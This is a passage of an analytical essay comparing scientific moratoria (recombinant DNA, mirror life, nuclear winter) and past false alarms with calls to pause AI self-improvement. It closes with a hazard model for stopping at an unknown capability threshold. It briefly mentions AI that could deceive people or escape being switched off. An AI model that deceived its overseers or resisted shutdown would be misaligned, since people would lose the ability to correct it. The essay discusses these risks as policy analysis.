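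The risk remained serious after the threshold was abandoned. In *Climate and Smoke*, Turco, Toon and colleagues (1990) reported that years of corrections had largely cancelled out, so the predicted effects had changed relatively little. They also found a new danger, severe damage to the ozone layer in the Northern Hemisphere. They were defending their own theory, so one might discount their findings somewhat. But later modelling made small wars look worse. Toon, Robock and Turco (2008), in *Environmental consequences of nuclear war*, concluded that a regional war with 100 Hiroshima-sized weapons would be a worldwide threat.

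A hundred such bombs amount to about 1.5 megatons and are a tenth of Sagan's threshold of 1,000 weapons. If the later modelling is right, people in a world that had disarmed to just under 1,000 weapons could have thought themselves safe and still suffered a global disaster. The threshold's critics were therefore probably right that the danger did not jump sharply at that level, but anyone who concluded that the danger had gone away was wrong. The nuclear powers never tested the policy, since their combined arsenals have stayed well above 1,000 weapons.

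### Recombinant DNA

Molecular biologists are the best-known example of scientists who stopped their own work. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and copy the result inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment when colleagues objected. They feared it might create an organism that could escape from the laboratory, survive in people and spread disease. This threshold was vaguer than a temperature or a number of warheads.

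In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* that asked researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the second would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The letter asked researchers to wait until they had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop such molecules from spreading.

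Biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments for about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work under containment, with more protection for experiments that seemed riskier. The precautions included sealed cabinets, filtered air, and bacteria so weakened that they could hardly live outside a laboratory. The participants left a few of the most dangerous experiments off limits. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the plan into detailed guidelines for the research it funded.

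Containment let biologists test the fear directly. In one set of experiments, they put the DNA of polyoma, a mouse virus, into *E. coli* in a high-security laboratory and exposed mice to the bacteria. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. Biologists also found that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut, and no outbreak followed years of experiments. The National Institutes of Health relaxed the guidelines from 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

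Later evidence suggests that no catastrophe was coming, so the moratorium probably didn't prevent one. It let people find that out in a safe order, with only a short delay. The moratorium was also easy to keep because the field was small, governments provided most of its money, and the first biotechnology companies built on the technique did not yet exist. The scientists postponed a few types of experiment and carried on with the rest of molecular biology.

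### Mirror life

Biologists have since asked for a much longer halt, this time on creating mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. All known life uses right-handed DNA and left-handed amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every such molecule. Evolution cannot produce one, because it would have to flip all the molecules at once, but chemists might one day assemble one.

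For a long time, creating mirror bacteria looked like an attractive goal. None of the 80 or 90 synthetic cell researchers at a 2018 workshop thought it was a bad idea, a participant recalled in The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to create mirror bacteria, advised against it. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, said that mirror bacteria might cause lethal infections in many plants and animals, including humans, and do irreversible harm to ecosystems.

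The argument about mirror bacteria involves the same kind of threshold as a chain reaction. A population of bacteria grows if the average cell leaves more than one surviving descendant. Natural bacteria rarely keep that up for long because immune systems, viruses and predators kill them. These attackers recognise molecules partly by shape, so many would fail against mirror-image ones. Mirror bacteria would also have trouble eating, since much of their food would have the wrong handedness. But *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, and a mirror version could do the same. Many places, including the insides of animals, contain enough of these nutrients. If being mirrored reduces deaths more than it reduces growth, the population could spread.

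The reasoning is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a September 2025 workshop where speakers disagreed about whether mirror cells could compete in natural environments. One speaker said that significant evidence for judging the threat was lacking, and another said that natural barriers might prevent anyone from making such an organism. These were individual views, and the workshop did not try to reach a consensus.

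The alleged critical step is the creation of a mirror cell that can replicate. In 2024, Adamala and colleagues thought this was at least a decade away, yet they wanted to stop well short of it. They argued that laboratories have accidents. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but evolution or human error might defeat that safeguard, and someone else could remove it on purpose. Once one group had published a method, others could copy it without the safeguards. No one could deploy enough antibiotics or resistant crops to protect whole ecosystems. Their argument therefore depends mainly on the severity of the harm and the lack of any way to recover from it, and only slightly on uncertainty about exactly where the threshold lies.

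They proposed that nobody make a complete mirror genome, or a full set of the proteins a mirror cell would need, so that several difficult and expensive steps would remain between existing science and a living mirror cell. Research on single mirror molecules could continue, because these cannot replicate and could make longer-lasting drugs. Most work on ordinary synthetic cells could continue too, but this leaves a gap, because anyone who learned to build an ordinary bacterium entirely from synthetic parts could then use the same method with mirror parts.

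The halt on creating mirror bacteria has held so far. In 2025 two of the authors wrote for Think Global Health that, to the best of their team's knowledge, all research with that aim had stopped. After a meeting at Asilomar that February, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers had signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, also found no known project in July 2026, although the EU, the United States and China had funded such work, in some cases as recently as 2019.

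People have found it harder to agree where the line should go. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that some scientists would forbid the mirror ribosome, a mirrored version of the machine that builds proteins in every cell. At the National Academies workshop, one participant thought it might be a red line because it could open a way to self-replication, while others asked how many hurdles would remain after it. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in its brief *Mirror Life*, wants a global forum to define red lines well before replication becomes feasible. Gérard Escher, a science adviser quoted in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), prefers a few clear, narrow lines to a sweeping framework.

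Governments are still at an early stage in dealing with mirror life. In November 2026, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) explained the basic idea to officials, with mirror life perhaps 10 to 30 years away. Two years of restraint is encouraging but proves little about whether the halt would hold under pressure, because nobody could have created mirror life in that time anyway. The halt will be seriously tested when a well-equipped laboratory could do so in a year.

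### The cases compared with AI

Four features help explain why people handled these warnings so differently. The first is an independent theory, meaning one that scientists have tested on other things before applying it to the danger. The second is a measurable margin, meaning that people can measure how far away the threshold is. The third is what people give up by stopping, and the fourth is a condition for ending the halt and resuming work.

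| Case | Independent theory | Measurable margin | Cost of stopping | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition | Strong | Yes, losses divided by gains | Very high in wartime | Calculated risk below a limit, if Buck was right |
| Colliders | Strong, apart from strange matter | Partly, by comparison with cosmic rays | Moderate | No halt took place |
| Nuclear winter | Moderate | No sharp level to measure from | High, since it meant disarming | None, since the cut was to be permanent |
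| Recombinant DNA | Weak at first | Only after tests in containment | Low | Hazards evaluated or spread prevented |
| Mirror life | Moderate | Roughly, in steps still to take | Low | Convincing evidence of safety |
| AI | Weak | For some abilities only | High | Mostly vague |

AI does worst on theory. The nearest thing to an energy balance for self-improving AI is r, the returns to software research. Eth and Davidson's range for r runs from 0.5 to 2, with the critical value of 1 in the middle. Konopinski and his colleagues would have faced the same uncertainty if their safety factor had been between a half and two. They could also exaggerate every danger and still get a reassuring answer, whereas exaggerating r predicts an intelligence explosion. Cosmic rays have also struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, but there is no comparable natural record for superintelligence.

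The formula of Ord and colleagues changes tiny probability estimates a lot and large ones hardly at all, and nobody offers a one in a billion estimate for advanced AI. Hubinger puts the risk of extinction above 10%, and a small chance of a flaw in his reasoning barely changes that estimate. The formula would matter a great deal if a developer presented a safety case that claimed a minute risk. METR's reviewers were already unwilling to rely on Anthropic's argument for the weaker claim that risk was low.

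Safety margins are easier to measure for AI than theory would suggest, but only for abilities such as hacking. When nobody can measure the danger itself, another way to keep a margin is to count the steps that remain, as biologists can with mirror life. They can do this because ordinary bacteria provide a list of the parts a mirror cell would need, and nobody has such a list for full recursive self-improvement (RSI).

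In terms of what a halt would give up, AI is much closer to the wartime bomb than to mirror life. Adamala and colleagues could readily recommend a halt because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without mirror bacteria. Ralston's exception for narrow tools would similarly preserve some of AI's benefits, but general-purpose models already do valuable work that such tools cannot, and most of the research that makes these models more useful also makes them more dangerous. A halt confined to full RSI would sacrifice far less, but it is unclear whether anyone could separate full RSI from other AI research.

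A condition for resuming work would be the easiest feature of these warnings to copy. Berg's letter specified what biologists were waiting for, and the statement on mirror life puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to go ahead. By contrast, outsiders can't check whether Amodei's condition for ending Anthropic's delay has been met.

Requiring evidence of safety is only useful if people can gather it without crossing the threshold. Biologists could do this with recombinant DNA because a weakened bacterium stayed weak while they studied it. For mirror life, they can expose immune cells to single mirror molecules, though this cannot fully show how a living mirror bacterium would behave. AI researchers can experiment on today's models, but Yudkowsky is more doubtful than Collier that they can learn much about a superintelligence this way. If Yudkowsky is right, a halt that required such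 evidence before ending might never end.

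## What critics' analogies with past alarms can show

Scientists took each of those earlier warnings seriously enough to check it. Many critics of a halt think the warnings about AI deserve less attention, because intelligent people have repeatedly predicted that some new development would soon bring disaster, and the disaster hardly ever came. Their argument is strongest as advice for someone who has not yet studied the details. The predictions about AI look like the earlier ones, so that person should start out thinking them unlikely and ask for strong evidence before believing them.

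The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sums up this attitude as "Crazy things rarely happen". The argument leaves open which of the five premises is false. That makes it hard to rebut, but it also means that good evidence for the premises can outweigh it.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, John Mueller (2026) places the argument in a long history of alarms. After the First World War, a British prime minister predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, like Mueller a political scientist, wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. Mueller adds that today's alarmists are more careful, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% can claim to have been 90% right if humanity survives.

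His first example of a false alarm is an odd one, because the next war did come and killed tens of millions of Europeans. The prime minister was right to be alarmed, although he was wrong about how bad the war would be and armies hardly used the poison gas that people had feared.

Other critics compare warnings about AI with more recent alarms. Smith (2026) chose the year 2000 computer bug in *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective*. Strom (2026) added climate change and Covid in *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID Rolled Up*, and Lind (2026) also chose Covid in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*. An Issues & Insights editorial, *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), compared Jacob Coxon's warning with a famous forecast of mass starvation.

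The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, writes that he has never seen anyone explain with any sophistication how a hostile superintelligence would manage to kill every human. This challenges the severity premise, and it would stand even if every historical analogy failed. The journalist Eoin Higgins (2026), in *Hyster-AI*, calls the fear of recursive self-improvement (RSI) "yet another hyster-AI panic", though he grants that RSI is concerning on the face of it. The fear is a panic only if it is out of proportion to the danger, and the history of other panics cannot show whether it is.

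### Trains, famine and the millennium bug

People who mock fears of technology often cite experts who supposedly thought that passengers on early trains would be unable to breathe at high speed. They usually name Dionysius Lardner, a London professor, but the car blog Hooniverse found no record that he held this opinion.

In a similar story, a Bavarian medical board supposedly warned in about 1835 that fast travel would cause "delirium furiosum", even in people who only watched a train go by, and asked for a fence at least six feet high on both sides of the track. *Expertise Lost* (Joerges, 1994), a partly satirical article, recounts how historians searched the Bavarian archives for this report without success. A transport archive in Nuremberg eventually concluded that the report had never existed. Generations of historians had cited one another. Hitler used the story in *Mein Kampf* to ridicule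 experts.

Opponents who wanted to stop the Great Western Railway argued that its Box Tunnel was dangerously long. According to Railway Wonders of the World, George Stephenson and Isambard Kingdom Brunel had to convince the House of Commons that engine fumes would not smother the passengers. The worry had some basis. In 1944 more than 500 people died of carbon monoxide poisoning when a steam train stalled in a tunnel near Balvano in southern Italy. Experts did make some mistakes. Railway Wonders of the World also reports a distinguished scientist's warning that passengers would certainly get pleurisy. But none of these people predicted a catastrophe for society as a whole, so we can learn little from these alarms about predictions of that kind.

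The population bomb is a much better example. In 1970 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve to death over the next ten years, or one to two billion in a world of about 3.7 billion. Famines killed far fewer, and the population has since more than doubled. Ehrlich can't claim that his warning prevented the disaster, because plant breeders had been working since the 1940s on the high-yield wheat that helped to avert it.

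Ehrlich went wrong by extending one trend, population growth, and assuming that food production could not keep up. Someone who extrapolates AI's abilities but assumes that security and oversight will stay as they are could make the same mistake. This lesson about method is useful whether or not AI is dangerous.

The Issues & Insights editorial is less fair to the climate activist Greta Thunberg. It quotes her as warning in 2018 that climate change would wipe out humanity unless people stopped using fossil fuels within five years. Even as quoted, the warning sets a deadline for acting, not a date for extinction. The deadline may well have been wrong, but humanity's survival so far does not refute it.

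The year 2000 bug, or Y2K, arose because many programs stored only the last two digits of the year and would have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Some people expected aircraft to crash and missiles to launch at midnight, but very little happened. Organisations had spent about $300 billion on preparations worldwide, according to The Conversation, and Britain alone had spent about £20 billion, according to Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*.

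Sceptics conclude that the experts had exaggerated, and they point to Italy, Russia and South Korea, which did much less and had few problems either. If the bug had been as dangerous as the loudest warnings claimed, these countries should have suffered badly. There are several other explanations:

- Russia and many poorer countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things broke down, as The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) pointed out. This explains Russia better than Italy.
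- Software companies distributed their corrections worldwide, so people who prepared also protected people who did not. The Conversation makes this argument.
- Outsiders may have misjudged who was prepared. A press report in the archive of the Cult Education Institute says that many countries worked hard in the last few months, and that assessments of their readiness had often relied on scarce or vague data. John Hamre, the US deputy defence secretary, admitted that the Pentagon may have assumed that the rest of the world did business as Americans did.

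The Y2K bug was real. Some satellites stopped working for hours, and Fox Business' *Y2K* reported that the research firm IDC estimated American organisations spent $134 billion on preparations and then $13 billion on repairs in 2000 and 2001. The experience of low-spending countries is fairly good evidence that aeroplanes would not have fallen out of the sky and that some of the money was wasted. But because those countries ran a good deal of software that others had already repaired, their experience is poor evidence that everyone could have ignored the problem.

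George Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, lists the Y2K bug among groundless alarms. Yet he worked on the problem in the British Cabinet Office and writes that nothing happened "because we were on top of it". If he is right, that work averted a disaster. Y2K also differs from AI in ways that made it easy to fix. Engineers knew what the fault was and when it would occur, and they could test a repaired system by setting its clock forward.

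Covid is a stranger choice because people who warned of a deadly disease were right. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. One can reasonably argue that governments overreacted, but that makes Covid an analogy for the remedy premise, not for the danger. Pitcher reverses the analogy by comparing people who fear AI to people who feared the vaccine.

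### False alarms about AI itself

Critics have better examples from the history of AI. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with ten times as many parameters as its predecessor, but published only a much smaller version. It gave "concerns about malicious applications" as its reason and described the decision as an experiment in responsible disclosure, as quoted in *GPT-2* (Shibuya, 2022). This wording was milder than "too dangerous to release", the phrase people remember. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

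OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 because it worried about fake news, impersonation and spam. GPT-2 looks weak today, so the episode suggests that developers can overrate the danger of their newest model when they can compare it only with weaker ones. But OpenAI had not predicted a catastrophe, and its caution made the public wait nine months.

The critics' best example is the open letter of March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio were among those who signed it. No leading company paused. Companies went on to build systems far more powerful than GPT-4, and no catastrophe followed. The best score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities rose from about 130 in mid-2024 to 174 by November 2026.

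This case avoids the usual weaknesses of such analogies. It concerns the same technology and many of the same people. Nobody paused, so supporters of the letter cannot say that a pause prevented a disaster, although companies did adopt safety frameworks later that year.

Still, the letter set a capability threshold for when to stop. It called for time to develop shared safety standards and did not claim that the first model beyond GPT-4 would be catastrophic. What we should learn from the uneventful years since then depends on what people expected. Suppose that in 2023 one person gave a 60% chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2026 and another gave 5%. The first thought survival 40% likely and the second 95%, so survival favours the second person's view by a little over two to one. That should noticeably reduce our confidence in anyone who expected disaster soon after GPT-4. It is much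 weaker evidence about full recursive self-improvement, which no company has reached.

The letter does support a narrower criticism, that people who ask for a pause can set the threshold much too early. If governments had enforced this one indefinitely, the world would have lost everything useful that later models have done, in exchange for safety from models that have not caused a catastrophe so far.

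More recently, in 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at hacking. The model found more than ten thousand serious software flaws. Anyone given the details could check whether a flaw was real, whereas the worry about GPT-2, which was also held back, was about what people might do with it.

Pitcher cites a similar warning from the 1990s, when people predicted that SATAN, a program that scanned computer networks for security holes, would cause fraud and chaos. He thinks it did no such harm because it was a controlled tool. In fact, anyone could download it, which makes it a better example of a false alarm than he realises. But SATAN looked for weaknesses that security experts already knew about, whereas Mythos Preview can find new ones that nobody has a fix ready for.

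If software companies fix these flaws before criminals discover them, there may be little damage. A future critic could then list Mythos Preview alongside GPT-2 as a false alarm.

### What a run of false alarms proves

In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander responded to the argument that AI will be safe because people once feared coffee would cause trouble and were wrong. He answered that one can just as easily name dangers that people did not fear enough, such as tobacco and lead in petrol. One false alarm shows only that false alarms happen, which nobody disputes. He added that even the fear of coffee had some basis, since rulers worried that coffee houses would breed revolution, and revolutionaries did organise in them.

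A critic could reply with a longer list, say 20 past warnings that were all false. If each had the same chance p of being true, the chance that all 20 would be false is (1 − p)²⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 14%, so the record is reasonably compatible with any p below that 95% upper bound.

A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a best guess for p, rather than an upper bound. It adds one to the number of true alarms and divides the result by the total number of alarms plus two. The rule assumes that, before seeing any cases, we considered every value of p equally likely.

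| False alarms in a row | 95% upper bound for the next | Laplace's estimate for the next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 33% |
| 5 | 45% | 14% |
| 10 | 26% | 8% |
| 20 | 14% | 5% |
| 50 | 6% | 2% |
| 100 | 3% | 1% |

Twenty false alarms are therefore a good reason to doubt someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain, but they do not refute someone who puts its probability at 10%. It would take 29 in a row to bring the upper bound below 10%. This partly answers Mueller's complaint, because a long enough series of outcomes can show that a 10% forecast was wrong, even though no single outcome can.

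The calculation also generously assumes that the warnings are independent and similar to the warning about AI, and that someone chose the 20 cases without knowing how they turned out. Critics usually choose cases because they were false alarms. If 80 out of 100 historical warnings were false, a diligent critic could list 20 false alarms and leave out all 20 warnings that came true. The list would look the same if only 20 of the 100 had been false.

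An honest survey of past alarms would have to include the ones that proved right. In 1974 two chemists warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. Scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to cut production of the gases. We tend to forget such cases when we think about alarmism, because a warning that comes true soon becomes ordinary knowledge.

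The ozone case also shows that people respond to warnings. A warning is usually a claim that disaster will follow if nobody acts. When people do act and no disaster follows, the action may have prevented it or the danger may never have been real, and we can't tell which from the outcome alone. We need further evidence, such as a comparison with the countries that spent little on Y2K, or the laboratory tests that eventually showed most recombinant DNA work to be harmless. Mueller himself approvingly quotes a newspaper's view that society "can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". If restraint helped prevent nuclear war, the Cold War is a poor argument for ignoring warnings.

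Predictions of extinction have a further problem, which Tegmark and Bostrom also found in the safety argument for colliders. Nobody is ever around to record that one came true. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed this effect in 2010 and called it the anthropic shadow. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe happens in some period and Q the chance that observers survive it. Among the histories that still contain observers, the share with a catastrophe in their past is:

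PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 20% and Q is 10%, this comes to 0.02 ÷ 0.82, or about 2.4%. The survivors would see a nearly clean record and might conclude that the danger was about an eighth of its actual size. If Q is zero, their record is clean no matter how high P is.

This removes one reason for comfort without adding any evidence that AI is dangerous. It doesn't affect the alarms about trains or Y2K, because those disasters would have left plenty of witnesses. It probably has only a modest effect on the nuclear forecasts, because even a very large nuclear war would have left many survivors. The absence of any technological disaster that killed a tenth of humanity is still mildly reassuring, because people would remember one.

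So the critics' argument supports only a low starting probability. Laplace's rule gives about 5% after 20 false alarms, or odds of 1 to 21. If the evidence specific to AI is twice as likely if the danger is real than if it is not, the odds become 2 to 21 and the chance of real danger about 9%. If it is ten times as likely, the odds become 10 to 21 and the chance 32%. After a hundred false alarms, the same tenfold evidence gives 9%. The history matters, but after a few dozen cases it matters less than how one interprets the evidence about AI. Even the starting figure of 5% is five times the risk that the passenger in Häggström's taxi refused to take.

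### Forecasts by the same people

Past failed predictions are stronger evidence against a new one when the same people made both by the same method. If a weather forecaster has wrongly predicted rain ten times, we have reason to doubt the eleventh forecast. Several critics make this kind of argument. Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. Ioan Marc Jones (2026) recalls in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* that Bill Gates said in 2004 that spam would disappear within two years, and that Musk once promised a man on Mars in ten years.

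These examples can fairly be used against Gates and Musk, but they concern other technologies and were mostly optimistic sales talk, so they are weak evidence about Evan Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk. A more relevant failure is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still train them. Yudkowsky's failed forecast about the village idiot and Einstein bears directly on his argument, because he based both on the same picture of how intelligence works.

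The overall record on capabilities nonetheless favours the alarmed side. Williams cites a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so in July 2025. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote a scenario for the years up to 2026 that has held up surprisingly well.

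This is a good reason to take such people seriously about how fast AI will improve, and so about the nearness premise. It is a weaker reason to trust them on severity. Predicting that a machine will solve hard mathematics problems takes different skills from predicting what it will do once nobody can switch it off, and no forecaster has a track record in the latter.

Many critics also suspect the forecasters' motives, since frightening claims about AI attract attention and money. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, reply that the heads of AI companies may be trying to fool the public and AI may still be deadly. Other critics doubt that the forecasters mean what they say. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, notes that most people who expected extinction within a few years would be frantic, while safety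 researchers discuss it in careful, clinical prose. He thinks the researchers are sincere but their calm makes them hard to believe. The forecasters' motives and tone cannot show whether RSI has a critical level, but they are reasons to give less weight to bare assertions and more to measurements that outsiders can check.

### The charge that forecasts of self-improvement are baseless

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, of the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, rejects forecasts of RSI, but her argument does not rely on past alarms. *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (Häggström, 2026) quotes it from a video. She says the claim that AI will probably become smarter than people by 2030 rests on the idea that machines will soon be able to build machines smarter than themselves. She argues that nobody can state exactly which operations this would take, since if people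 knew, they would already have built such a machine. She concludes that the idea is "purely speculative" and gives no rational basis for concern.

Häggström, who works at the same institute, replies that her argument proves too much. Its only premise about AI is that the technology does not exist yet, so it would apply equally to every other future technology. Economists' growth forecasts would be baseless, because they depend on inventions nobody has made yet. So would the 1939 letter from Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warning President Roosevelt about atomic weapons.

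His reply is convincing, and a more direct one is that people often produce things without being able to specify the steps in advance. Developers train AI models by adjusting billions of numbers automatically, and nobody could write down the operations that the finished model carries out. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Nobody could have listed the steps of the proof a year earlier, because that would have required already having the proof. By Hattiangadi's reasoning, it would have been baseless to expect AI to help solve such a problem soon.

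A weaker version of her point still holds. If nobody knows what full RSI requires, nobody should be very confident of a date for it, and "likely by 2030" needs more support than the idea of a feedback loop. Häggström refers her to Eth and Davidson, whose work provides some. But their range for r, the returns to software research, includes values above and below the critical value, so it is a better reason for concern than for confidence in that forecast.

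Supporters of a halt rely on a premise close to hers. They too say that nobody knows what it would take to reach the dangerous level, and they infer that the level might be close. Not knowing this does not show whether the danger is near or far away.

### The alarmists' own analogies

Four tests have done most of the work so far, and they apply to both sides:

1. Record: did informed people really make the claim at the time?
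2. Trial: did events test the claim, or did people avoid the danger?
3. Mechanism: does the case resemble AI in the respect that matters to the argument?
4. Selection: would the person have chosen the case if it had turned out differently?

People who fear AI like to tell a story about Ernest Rutherford, which Häggström also tells. On 11 September 1933 Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, said that anyone who hoped to get power from atoms was "talking moonshine". The next day Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story does well on the first two tests but badly on the last, because people tell it for the reason that Rutherford was wrong, and nobody tells stories about the many times physicists correctly said that a perpetual motion machine was impossible. Alexander admitted that he had liked the story and that it has the same form as the argument about coffee.

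Häggström uses such an example against the claim that no unbuilt technology deserves concern. One counterexample is enough to refute that universal claim, but it cannot show that superintelligence is likely. The coffee example likewise refutes only the claim that every alarm is justified, which nobody makes.

Yudkowsky's space probe examples have a similar selection problem. Viking 1 landed on Mars at its first attempt and worked for six years, far longer than planned, before it lost contact. The two Voyager probes, which NASA launched in 1977, kept working for decades. Failures show how an irreversible mistake can happen, which is his main reason for citing them, but to learn how often such mistakes happen, we would have to count the successes too.

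The step from chimpanzees to humans is a different kind of analogy because it concerns the mechanism itself, but it is only one case. Critics also offer an analogy about mechanism. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, observes that markets predict and steer the world and have brought prosperity, though nobody designed or fully understands them. This shows that people can benefit from a powerful system they do not understand. But markets consist of people and firms that need workers and customers, and AI that could do without people would lack this restraint.

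| Analogy | Side it favours | What it can show | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffocating trains | Critics | Stories about foolish experts spread easily | Partly legend, and nobody predicted a general catastrophe |
| Population bomb | Critics | Extending one trend can mislead | Concerned food, not a self-improving technology |
| Y2K | Critics | Loud warnings can exaggerate a real fault | People repaired most of the fault |
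| 2023 letter | Critics | A line can be far too early | Says little about full RSI |
| Rutherford and Szilard | Alarmists | Leading experts can wrongly rule something out | Gives no idea how often they do |
| Space probes | Alarmists | Some mistakes cannot be corrected | Leaves out the missions that succeeded |

Finally, some comparisons assume the existence premise and so cannot be evidence for it. Häggström's drive through fog near the Grand Canyon and Krueger's runaway train both include a cliff from the start. They can help people think about what to do if there may be an edge ahead, but they do not show whether there is one. A story about a driver who braked for a shadow would likewise not show that the road is clear.

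## Whether an unknown threshold calls for stopping, slowing or continuing

Häggström's fog comparison is a good way to ask what people should do if a threshold may be ahead and nobody can see it. A driver is doing 90 km/h somewhere near the Grand Canyon, in fog so thick that he can hardly see his hand. When Amodei first proposed pacing, Häggström compared it to slowing to 50 km/h. His conclusion was "You need to stop the car!", because at 50 km/h it would still go over the edge, only a little later.

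Amodei judges a slowdown by what people would do with the extra time. He thinks they could have done little with it in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls the models of 2026 an almost endless "gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. In his second essay, Amodei argues that the choices of developers and governments change the chance of disaster, so building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds.

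The two men disagree about whether time changes what happens at the edge. It doesn't for the driver in the fog, because he learns nothing on the way and his brakes don't improve.

### Waiting periods

In his second essay, Amodei proposes a law that would stop companies from using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones for a set time, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could lengthen this period. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which it calls an experiment. Safety and security work is exempt, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported Amodei as saying that the company might lengthen the wait, and that even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

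This offer made Häggström change his 50 km/h to 85. He assumed that AI would get out of control after six more generations of Claude, and that nothing else would advance during the waits. Under those assumptions, the waits would add 6 × 14 = 84 days. By the same arithmetic, the periods that Amodei wants in law would add 360 to 540 days. The real delay would be shorter, because a company can keep using people and older AIs to improve its next model during each wait.

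However, a waiting period sets a minimum time between generations, so it matters more as self-improvement gets faster. If a generation takes three months, a 14-day wait lengthens it by about 15%. If AI cut that to two days, the same wait would make each generation eight times as long. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait allows four. Delayed neutrons similarly gave the operators of Fermi's pile minutes to act, without changing k. The wait is useful only if people can detect a problem in that time and no single generation adds too much capability.

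### Weighing one more step

A small model shows what the choice depends on. Let c be the capability that AI has reached and T the critical level, which nobody knows. F(c) is the chance that T is no higher than c, and f(c) is the density of T, which measures how much of the chance lies close to c. If AI has reached c without a catastrophe, T must be higher. The hazard, the chance of passing T per unit of further capability, is then:

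h(c) = f(c) / (1 − F(c))

Dividing by 1 − F(c) removes the levels that AI has already passed safely. If the hazard is 0.2, a step of 0.1 has about a 2% chance of passing T.

Let b be the benefit of one more unit of capability and L the loss from passing the threshold T. A small further step is worth taking as long as b > h(c) × L.

Suppose someone thinks T is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. Then f(c) is 1/10 and 1 − F(c) is (10 − c)/10, so the hazard is 1/(10 − c). The hazard rises with every safe step because the range where T could still be gets smaller.

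Another person doesn't even know the order of magnitude of T, and thinks the probability that T is above c is c^(−α), for c above 1. This power law has a hazard of α/c, which falls as c rises. The further AI has come without harm, the more likely it is that T is on a much larger scale. The exponential distribution lies between these two cases because its hazard is constant. The table uses α = 1 for the power law and a mean of 5 for the exponential distribution.

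| Capability reached | Hazard if T is uniform from 0 to 10 | Hazard if T is exponential | Hazard if T follows a power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.11 |

If a catastrophe would cancel the benefit of five units of capability, a step is worth taking only when the hazard is below 0.2. The person with the uniform prior (the distribution someone starts from) should continue to 5 and stop there. Given the same safe record, the person with the power law should do the opposite, refusing a small step below 5 and accepting any step above it.

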